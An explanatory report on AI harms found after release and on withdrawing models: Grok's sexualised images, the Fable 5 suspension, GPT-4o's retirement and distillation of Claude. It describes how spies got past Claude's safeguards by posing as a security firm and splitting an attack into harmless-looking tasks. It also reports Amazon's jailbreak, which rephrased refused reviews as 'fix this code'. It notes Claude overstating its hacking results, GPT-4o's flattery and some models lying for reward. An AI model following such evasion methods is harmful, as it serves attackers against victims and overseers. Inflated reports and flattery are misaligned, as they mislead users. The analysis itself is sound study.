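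Two groups estimated how many such pictures there were. In the New York Times report *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked some by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

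The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimates in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images, drawn from 4.6 million, as sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in all. Because 101 is a small count, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

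The higher estimate includes men and children as well as women, and counts swimwear. The centre didn't see the users' requests, so it can't say how many of the people pictured had consented or how many pictures showed nobody real. The centre is also not neutral, since Musk sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending. But the newspaper did its own count with a narrower definition and still found well over a million.

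X first responded on 8 or 9 January, when it limited the feature to paying users. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, and DW reported that it was also blocking some requests by location. These measures greatly reduced such images on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half the images in its late December sample showed people in minimal clothing, compared with fewer than 10% by 13 and 14 January.

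The correction came 16 days after the feature became popular, although everyone could see the problem because Grok was posting the pictures publicly. At the centre's estimated rate, each extra day added some 270,000 sexualised images. The correction also covered only one way of reaching the model. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual images in private, and AI Forensics reported that these images were far more explicit than anything Grok posted on X.

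Removing the existing pictures took longer. On 15 January, a day after the tighter restriction, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the picture's direct web address could often still view it. X's filters were little help because such filters mostly compare uploads with a list of images already known to the authorities, and Grok's pictures were new.

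X nevertheless had an advantage that platforms usually lack. Its own chatbot had posted the pictures from a single account, so X could in principle have hidden them all at once and restored the harmless ones later. Outside researchers compiled more than four million links. X's main difficulty was therefore probably deciding how many harmless pictures it was willing to take down with the others, rather than finding them. X could not remove copies that users had already saved or sent elsewhere.

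According to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue in Musk's chosen court*, victims who ask Grok to delete fake nudes of them may lose the choice of where to sue, presumably because using Grok means accepting its terms. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that Grok was still hosting explicit AI-made content.

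More of the harm came to light in September 2026. The Canadian Center for Child Protection had identified 65 cases in which Grok made sexualised or exploitative images of children before X stopped it, according to *Despite pledges from Musk, child sexual abuse material persists on X*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. Some of the children were victims of earlier abuse whom the police already knew. X told the newspaper that it had zero tolerance for such material and had reported 1.3 million images to the American clearing house that year. In October Ofcom, the British communications regulator, was still considering whether X had broken the law, including in how it handled users' reports.

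### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored them. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. To get past Claude's safeguards, they claimed to work for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for a handful of important decisions.

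Once inside the victims' systems, Claude collected passwords, created back doors for later use, copied private data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish how much data the hackers took.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It spent about ten days working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts as it identified them, and told the affected organisations and the authorities. Those ten days exclude the time before detection, and Anthropic didn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long the exposure lasted. They also have little means of checking the rest of the account, and some security researchers complained that it contained too few technical details for others to use. Anthropic did disclose that Claude had sometimes overstated its results and claimed to have passwords that didn't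 work, which was unflattering to its product.

Going back to an earlier version of Claude would not have addressed the problem, since no recent update had caused it. Anthropic needed to identify the users, and because it hosted the model, it had the records to do so and could ban them. But bans don't recover stolen data. Stolen passwords work until their owners change them, and back doors stay open until someone finds them. The hackers could also open new accounts or switch to another company's model.

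### Why developers notice some harms late

Microsoft and OpenAI learned quickly about hostile or flattering chatbots because users posted the evidence. Adam Raine's conversations were private until his family's lawsuit made them public, more than four months after he died. The delay was almost six months for Mathias Habib and 11 months for Alice Carrier. OpenAI already had the text, and the Raine and Habib families both allege that the company could have flagged the danger. But correctly detecting that one person is in crisis doesn't show whether the model is making such crises worse. To learn that, someone has to compare many conversations and find out what happened to the people afterwards.

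Death statistics are unlikely to reveal this harm. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were typical, about 1,400 of them would die that way every week whatever the chatbot did. A fault that raised the rate by 1% would kill about 14 more people a week, or 700 a year, and national figures would not show it. A 1% reduction would be just as hard to see, so neither OpenAI nor its critics can say with confidence what ChatGPT's overall effect on suicide has been.

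Searching the conversations directly is difficult too. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so reviewers would have to read about 12 flagged messages for each correct one.

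People who misuse a model often try to stay hidden, and the spies who used Claude made each request look like routine work. A developer sees the commands but often can't tell whether the user has permission to test the system they target. Many people who used Grok's app had no reason to hide anything from xAI, but the outsiders whose complaints had forced X to act in January couldn't see the pictures made there. Even on X, researchers depended on spot checks because the company restricts access to its data.

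A developer's records contain what a user asked and what the model answered, but seldom what the user then did. In 2025 OpenAI normally deleted its abuse-monitoring records of API traffic after 30 days, and it let some approved business customers avoid having their content stored at all. There are good reasons to limit storage, since stored conversations can leak, and hospitals and law firms may be unable to use a service that keeps them. But a developer that learns of a harm after six months may no longer be able to tell how many other people were affected.

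Late discovery and lasting harm together can make a test worth its cost before an API release. In the earlier calculation, the test was worth $0.1m, because the fault did $1m of harm a day for four days and the harm then stopped. Suppose each day of exposure also causes $9m of harm that continues after the correction, such as pictures that stay in circulation. The test is then worth $1m. If the developer also takes 40 days to correct the fault, the test is worth $10m, twice its assumed cost of $5m. Hosting still prevents most of the harm. The same test would be worth $91m before publishing the weights, because the fault would then persist for a year.

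## Who decides to withdraw a model, and do they follow through?

When a developer knows about a problem, someone still has to decide to restrict or withdraw the model. The evidence may be incomplete, and the company usually loses money by acting. In June 2026 Anthropic kept a model on sale until the US government forced it to stop. In August 2025 OpenAI removed a model, then brought it back when users protested.

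### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted companies use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. It released Fable 5 for general use, with classifiers to block dangerous requests about hacking.

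According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, private testers and the US and British governments spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But Anthropic expected people to find narrower ones, and it planned to detect and stop successful attacks after release. It required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate. The release therefore relied on later corrections as well as on precaution.

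Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards. Amazon offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service and has invested at least $13bn in the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on Thursday 11 June. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

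The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A person at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Officials complained that they couldn't reach Amodei. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* reports that someone close to the company replied that officials first contacted Amodei around noon, that he joined them about an hour and a quarter later, and that Anthropic offered other executives in the meantime.

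At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. American export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order didn't require a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality and had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. Officials seem to have intended this. Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him the company couldn't keep the model available under these terms, the Wall Street Journal reported.

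The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) estimated that roughly 100 organisations had access to Mythos 5 at that point. Anthropic restored Fable on its own services first and promised to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on Amazon's platform on 1 July.

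### Was the jailbreak serious enough to justify a withdrawal?

The most detailed outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes her description. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with deliberate flaws, and asked Fable to review it for security problems. When Fable refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that test the repairs. A repair reveals where the weakness was, so an attacker could in principle exploit it in unrepaired copies, but would still have to do most of that work themselves.

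Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only worked on requests within the classifiers' safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

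Anthropic's account is weaker because its later list of what Fable's classifiers should block includes developing exploits. By that list, Fable probably should have refused to write the exploit code, however easily other models could write it. The comparison with other models also covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, so it shows that those tasks were easy but not how far the technique would get on a hard one. thezvi, who thinks the alarm was baseless, proposes testing this by taking real, unrepaired software in which Mythos found a weakness that other models couldn't, then trying to exploit it using Fable and the technique.

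A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that there would have been no order if the company had fixed the fault or paused access. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a report that officials also thought a China-linked group might already have used the jailbreak, though their evidence was unclear and Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company.

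The jailbreak was minor, judging by the published evidence. But Anthropic had to decide on Friday, before it finished the tests it later relied on, and thezvi argues that it should have taken Fable down first and disputed the request afterwards. One day offline would have been much less disruptive than 19 days, and it would have set a precedent for complying with better-founded requests. He would make an exception if officials knew the claim was false and a voluntary withdrawal might never end.

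Anthropic objected to the standard, writing that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be cause for recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same rule across the industry would essentially stop new releases. This argument is strong against a long recall, since people can probably find some narrow jailbreak in any current model, but weaker against a pause of a few hours while specialists check whether a particular jailbreak is narrow.

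### What the withdrawal cost, and how fast it worked

Customers who had built Fable into their products had to switch models that night. Notion, the maker of note-taking and office software, disabled Fable at 11:04 p.m. Eastern time, about an hour after users lost access, according to the log in Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). It moved its customers' automated agents to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Cosmic, a content-management company, also moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8, and claims in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that they kept running with no downtime. Cosmic's agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after Fable returned, unless customers switched them back.

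So a withdrawal can cause fairly little disruption to ordinary work if an older model remains available and someone has prepared the switch. It helped that Fable was only three days old. The disruption was probably greater for the security teams using Mythos 5, for whom an older model was a poor substitute. A law firm's analysis in National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, also warned companies that their software might still call the suspended models indirectly, for example through a setting that automatically selects the newest model.

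Fable returned with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's measure, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has not said how many more. The correction therefore continues to inconvenience users who do a lot of programming, even though the withdrawal has ended.

The episode is good evidence that a company can withdraw a model quickly, since Anthropic cut off a model available to hundreds of millions of people less than five hours after receiving the order. The model had been available for about three and a half days, similar to the time OpenAI took to make its first fix to the flattering version of GPT-4o. If Amazon had found a dangerous jailbreak, an attacker who discovered it on the first day could have used it throughout that period.

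The withdrawal is much weaker evidence that Anthropic was ready to act on its own. The company had declined to withdraw the model voluntarily, and did so under threat of criminal and civil penalties. Because it believed this model was safe, its refusal doesn't show that it would have kept a truly dangerous one online. But in judging the danger, it was also judging its own safeguards. Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for settling their dispute, and the company couldn't restrict access as the order demanded without cutting off everyone.

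### OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. It did this to simplify the product so that users no longer had to choose between models, not to correct a safety fault. It had, however, rolled back GPT-4o in April for flattering users.

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which had about 700 million weekly users, many of them complained. Some had arranged their work around the model, and others missed its warmth and compared losing it to losing a friend. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that paying subscribers would be able to use it again. Within a week all of them could, but free users did not get it back. Altman also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

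On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, this time with 15 days' notice. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now had more of the warmth people liked. If that share applies to the 800 million weekly users reported the previous autumn, it comes to about 800,000 people. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT for some weeks longer, and the announcement did not affect the API.

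Paying users could still use GPT-4o for about six months after OpenAI first removed it. During that time, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. In October, OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5 handled sensitive conversations better than GPT-4o, but it kept offering GPT-4o for more than three months afterward. It had begun sending some sensitive messages to other models, which would have reduced the danger, and removing GPT-4o abruptly might have distressed the people it was worried about. Even so, the reason OpenAI gave publicly for retiring the model was low use, not the risk.

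The protest came partly from the quality that worried OpenAI, the model's tendency to encourage emotional dependence. A model with this fault will have users who fight to keep it, which makes it harder to withdraw. This won't apply to every fault, since few people would campaign to keep a model that insults them.

### Official powers to restrict or withdraw a model

If developers hesitate, governments can try to make them act. The clearest power over general-purpose models comes from Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. It lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is formally a request, but a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover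 of $20bn, the maximum would be $600m.

The Commission would normally build up to such a request in steps. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risk, and it can then demand documents and evaluate the model through the API or with deeper access. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office, which supervises these models, may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers there legally binding. The Commission may require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Act doesn't attach that condition to withdrawal, which need only be necessary and appropriate.

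Providers also have a right to be heard, usually with at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. The European procedure would have given Anthropic, which had 90 minutes, time to present its tests. But a dangerous jailbreak could do a great deal of damage in ten working days, so the emergency exception matters a lot. The Commission had apparently not used Article 93 by early October 2026. National authorities in the EU can also order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system, meaning a product built on a model, within 15 working days at most.

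Regulators have more often acted against AI models under laws written for other purposes. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an order that stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April after giving users more information and adding age checks. OpenAI could comply without a global shutdown because a company can roughly tell which country a user is in, though it usually can't tell their nationality.

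The Fable order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review. Its legal basis is doubtful. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those reached only through an API. API customers never receive the model itself, so thezvi thinks a literal reading of the law might have let Anthropic keep serving them. But he thinks trying would have been reckless, and the law makes such orders hard to challenge in court.

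In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly, but the governor vetoed it. The disputes over Fable and GPT-4o were instead about whether to use that ability. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts, but it thinks the June order met neither condition.

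A government can order a developer to withdraw a model, which partly answers the worry that developers won't follow through. The first forced withdrawal of a frontier model also led to more testing before release. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first, and another person familiar with the matter called this a de facto licensing regime. To settle the dispute, Anthropic offered to give officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards.

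### Why developers hesitate

A developer that withdraws a model loses revenue immediately, and its customers may not come back. Anthropic had recently raised $65bn at a valuation of $965bn and filed to list its shares when it suspended Fable, and OpenAI, SpaceX and Google were competing for the same customers. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the open letter, said that companies were signing backup contracts with foreign suppliers and setting up open-weight models because American ones might become unavailable overnight. A developer that withdraws a model voluntarily risks the same loss of trust, although customers may forgive a short pause if the developer explains it clearly.

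Liability, by contrast, gives companies a reason to withdraw a faulty model. A company that keeps selling a model after learning of a fault makes it easier for victims to argue that it ignored the danger, and the lawsuits over GPT-4o have increased the legal risk of delay. But companies may also fear that a correction will look like an admission of guilt. Partly to remove this fear, American courts generally don't let a jury treat a later safety improvement as proof of negligence. California, where most of the GPT-4o cases are, makes an exception for claims that a product was defective.

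Concern for its reputation can lead a company either to withdraw a model or to keep it available. Meta withdrew its Instagram feature within days because keeping it had become embarrassing, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o because its removal had embarrassed the company. Both companies went along with the loudest public complaint. People harmed by a jailbreak may never learn that an AI model was involved, in which case they can't exert the same pressure.

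These incentives can distort the decision. Suppose, for example, that a developer receives a credible report of a jailbreak. Pausing the model for a day would cost the company $20m in revenue and its users $30m in lost work. If the report is serious, leaving the model on would do $1bn of harm that day. A pause reduces expected total losses if the chance that the report is serious exceeds 5% (50/1,000). A developer that pays for only a fifth of the harm and ignores its users' losses will pause only if that chance exceeds 10% (20/200). If it also expects a pause to cost it $40m in lost customer or investor confidence, the threshold rises to 30% (60/200).

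At a 20% chance, this developer would leave the model on even though the expected harm would be four times the cost of pausing. It might also underestimate that chance, since it built the safeguards and has just told the public that they are strong. A government that bears none of the lost revenue can make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model over something trivial.

### Deciding in advance

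One remedy is to set the triggers for a correction before release, when there is no particular report to argue about. O'Brien and colleagues suggested automatic triggers for suspending a service. A trigger for disputed reports would also need a deadline and a default action. For example, a developer could promise that if a recognised partner reports a jailbreak and the developer can't show within four hours that the jailbreak is minor, it will restrict the affected feature until it can show this.

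The default could be something less than a full withdrawal. Anthropic can widen the safety margin of its classifiers and already sends blocked requests to an older model. It could perhaps have blocked far more security-related coding requests for a weekend while specialists studied Amazon's report. Programmers would have found this annoying, but most users would hardly have noticed. It might not have satisfied officials who were demanding a fix or a withdrawal.

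How sensitive a trigger should be depends on how reliable the reports are. With the figures above, if one report in ten is serious, pausing the model for a day after each of ten reports costs $500m and prevents $1bn of harm. If only one in fifty is serious, preventing the same $1bn costs $2.5bn. If anyone could set off the trigger, competitors would also be tempted to send alarming reports about a rival's model. Developers would need to limit the trigger to trusted reporters or have someone independent check the reports quickly.

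Severity scales are meant to help with that check. Anthropic is drafting one for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The combined score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for example if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it.

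A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores CJS-0, the bottom of the scale. By Anthropic's account, other models could do everything Fable did in Amazon's report, so that jailbreak would probably have scored CJS-0, which would have supported the company's refusal to withdraw the model. That score may well be right. But Anthropic, which lost the June dispute, wrote the first draft of the rules for the next one, and assessors following that draft would not count the failure of a safeguard as serious in itself. The score also falls as other models improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it would have scored higher then than now, when every scanner detects it.

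The scale also doesn't yet commit anyone to withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary mitigations immediately once it confirms the severity. It sets no deadline for that confirmation, and its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Much of the harm there would happen before Anthropic had to act. Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which should at least help it notice jailbreaks sooner.

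Rehearsals would test the parts of the process that a written rule leaves out. Cybersecurity teams regularly practise responding to simulated attacks, and a developer could do the same with a simulated jailbreak late on a Friday. Staff would have to find the person with authority to switch the model off, agree on the severity, warn customers and cloud partners, and move traffic to an older model. The June dispute suggests complications to include, such as an unreachable chief executive, a report the company thinks is wrong, and an order it could carry out only for all users at once. A drill can't reproduce the pressure of losing real revenue, but if developers published the results, outsiders could see how long it took to get from report to correction, including the time spent deciding.

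## Can distillation copy a model before it is withdrawn?

Before a developer withdraws a model, other companies may already have collected millions of its answers and trained their own models on them. After the withdrawal, those models keep whatever abilities they gained, and the original developer cannot correct them.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. AI companies routinely distil their own models, because training a small model on a large one's answers is much cheaper than bringing it to the same standard from scratch. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI share information. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) contrasts this authorised distillation with adversarial distillation, which often breaks the terms on which the teacher's developer sells access.

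The distiller starts with its own pretrained model, which has already learned language and general knowledge from an enormous amount of text. It then chooses prompts that exercise the skills it wants to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical example, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request looks ordinary, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A distiller can also reuse its own customers' questions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, which also develops AI models, replayed its users' conversations through Claude.

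The distiller then collects the teacher's answers and, if possible, its reasoning, which is the working a model writes out before it answers. Reasoning gives the student far more to copy, because the answer to a maths problem may be a single number while the working may run to hundreds of tokens, and the student can learn from each one. Anthropic therefore hides Claude's full reasoning from customers and shows a summary, but distillers look for prompts that make the model write it out anyway.

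During training, the student predicts each answer one token at a time. For each token, the training program calculates

loss = −log P

where P is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote, and the logarithm is the natural one. If the student gave that token a 10% chance, the loss is 2.3. The program adjusts the student's weights to lower the loss, which falls to 0.5 when the chance reaches 60%. After enough answers, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

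Some distillers have the teacher score the student's own answers, then use those scores for reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude in this way. When Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models in 2025, a student that attempted problems and had the teacher correct it solved 74% of the problems in a maths competition, compared with 55% for one that only copied finished answers. But Alibaba owned both models and could see the probability the teacher gave to every possible token, whereas a company distilling a rival's model usually sees only the text.

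Finally, the distiller tests the student on problems it hasn't seen, and collects more answers where it still does badly.

Distillation is easier to attempt than stealing a model's weights, but it gives a less complete result. A thief has to break into the developer's systems, and gets an exact copy with every ability of the original, including those nobody has yet discovered. A distiller sends requests as a customer would, though often under a false name, and ends up with a different model that resembles the original in some respects. The distiller also needs a capable model to start from and the computers to train it.

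### What passes to the student

Early attempts at distillation copied a model's style better than its ability. Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the answers at first rated the imitations about as good as ChatGPT. But the imitations often got facts wrong, and more careful tests showed that they had closed little of the gap except on tasks well covered by the copied answers.

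Reasoning turned out to be easier to pass on. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning collected from a Google model. Its score on a difficult maths competition rose from about a quarter to about half, though part of the gain came from a separate trick that made it think for longer. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the training probably brought out skills the model had already acquired in pretraining. This suggests that distillation works best for ways of solving problems and worst for broad knowledge, which a student model can't get from answers that don't contain it.

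A student can also pick up traits that aren't visible in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a teacher model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies also transferred this way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. But the effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same model or nearly the same one. Rivals who copy Claude normally start from their own models, which are therefore unlikely to pick up its hidden traits this way.

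For catastrophic misuse, it matters most whether a student model can gain dangerous abilities from training data that barely mentions them. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distilling a frontier model helped the student acquire dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the answers contained little about either subject, because general reasoning is useful for both. This is plausible, but Anthropic describes neither the experiment nor the size of the effect, and it has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation.

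The student doesn't inherit most of the teacher's safeguards, because safety classifiers, account bans and monitoring are on the developer's servers rather than in the model. The student could learn to refuse dangerous requests if the distiller trained it on the teacher's refusals, but the distiller can leave those out. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the result may be a powerful model without appropriate safety measures.

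General good behaviour sometimes seems to survive distillation. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). Anthropic accuses both companies of distilling Claude. In scenarios that offered a reward for lying, K3 lied about 1% of the time, much like Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GLM lied in 63% to 69% of cases when it had no instructions, and in 20% to 40% when told that it was an assistant of any kind. A distilled model's honesty therefore depends heavily on the rest of its training. Honesty also wouldn't stop K3 from helping someone make a weapon, and thezvi, in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, saw no sign of safeguards against biological misuse.

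### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run thousands of accounts at once and replace any that Anthropic bans.

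Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It compared MiniMax's activity with its published product plans, and other firms told Anthropic they had seen the same actors on their services. This evidence is fairly specific, though outsiders can't inspect the records.

In September Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It described Alibaba's as the largest it had measured and said Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models. It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude, passing off the answers as their own models' work and saving them for training. SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company.

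Anthropic gave totals for five of the seven. The table also shows how many exchanges each company would collect at its average rate in three and a half days, which is how long Fable 5 was on sale in June before Anthropic suspended it. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that both companies were active throughout the three months.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic counted | Period in 2026 | Average per day | In 3½ days at that rate |
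|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | 5.7 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | 875,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 864,000 | 3 million |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | 70,000 |

On 8 September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun, and claimed that the Chinese government probably knew. They also claimed that distillation forms the core of these companies' AI development, which is a much stronger claim than Anthropic's.

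The advisory lists the American models that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly copied, but it doesn't show how the agencies know, and some entries look wrong. It states that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, so nobody outside those companies could have used them by mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The general accusation may still be true, but these mistakes make it risky to rely on the advisory for which model was copied to train which.

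Ruberry's (2026) *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* reported that OpenAI made a separate accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI traced an effort to extract hidden reasoning back to 1 July. The requests peaked on 24 and 25 July, with up to 16,000 from more than 4,000 users, and OpenAI later found over 15,000 users with similar prompts. It believed that people associated with Moonshot formed the core of the group but wasn't sure that all the users belonged to it. OpenAI stressed that nobody had broken into its systems. The peak came more than a week after Moonshot launched K3, so those requests can't have contributed to the launched model.

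### Denials and doubts

According to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Chinese officials had called earlier complaints of this kind from American companies groundless. Other critics accept that distillation happens but deny that it is theft. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several AI experts called the White House's July accusation against Moonshot political or reckless and pointed out that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. Fortune (2026) had already described a years-long debate over where fraud ends and industry practice begins. Whether distillation is theft matters to courts, but it doesn't change what happens to a model's abilities after its developer withdraws it.

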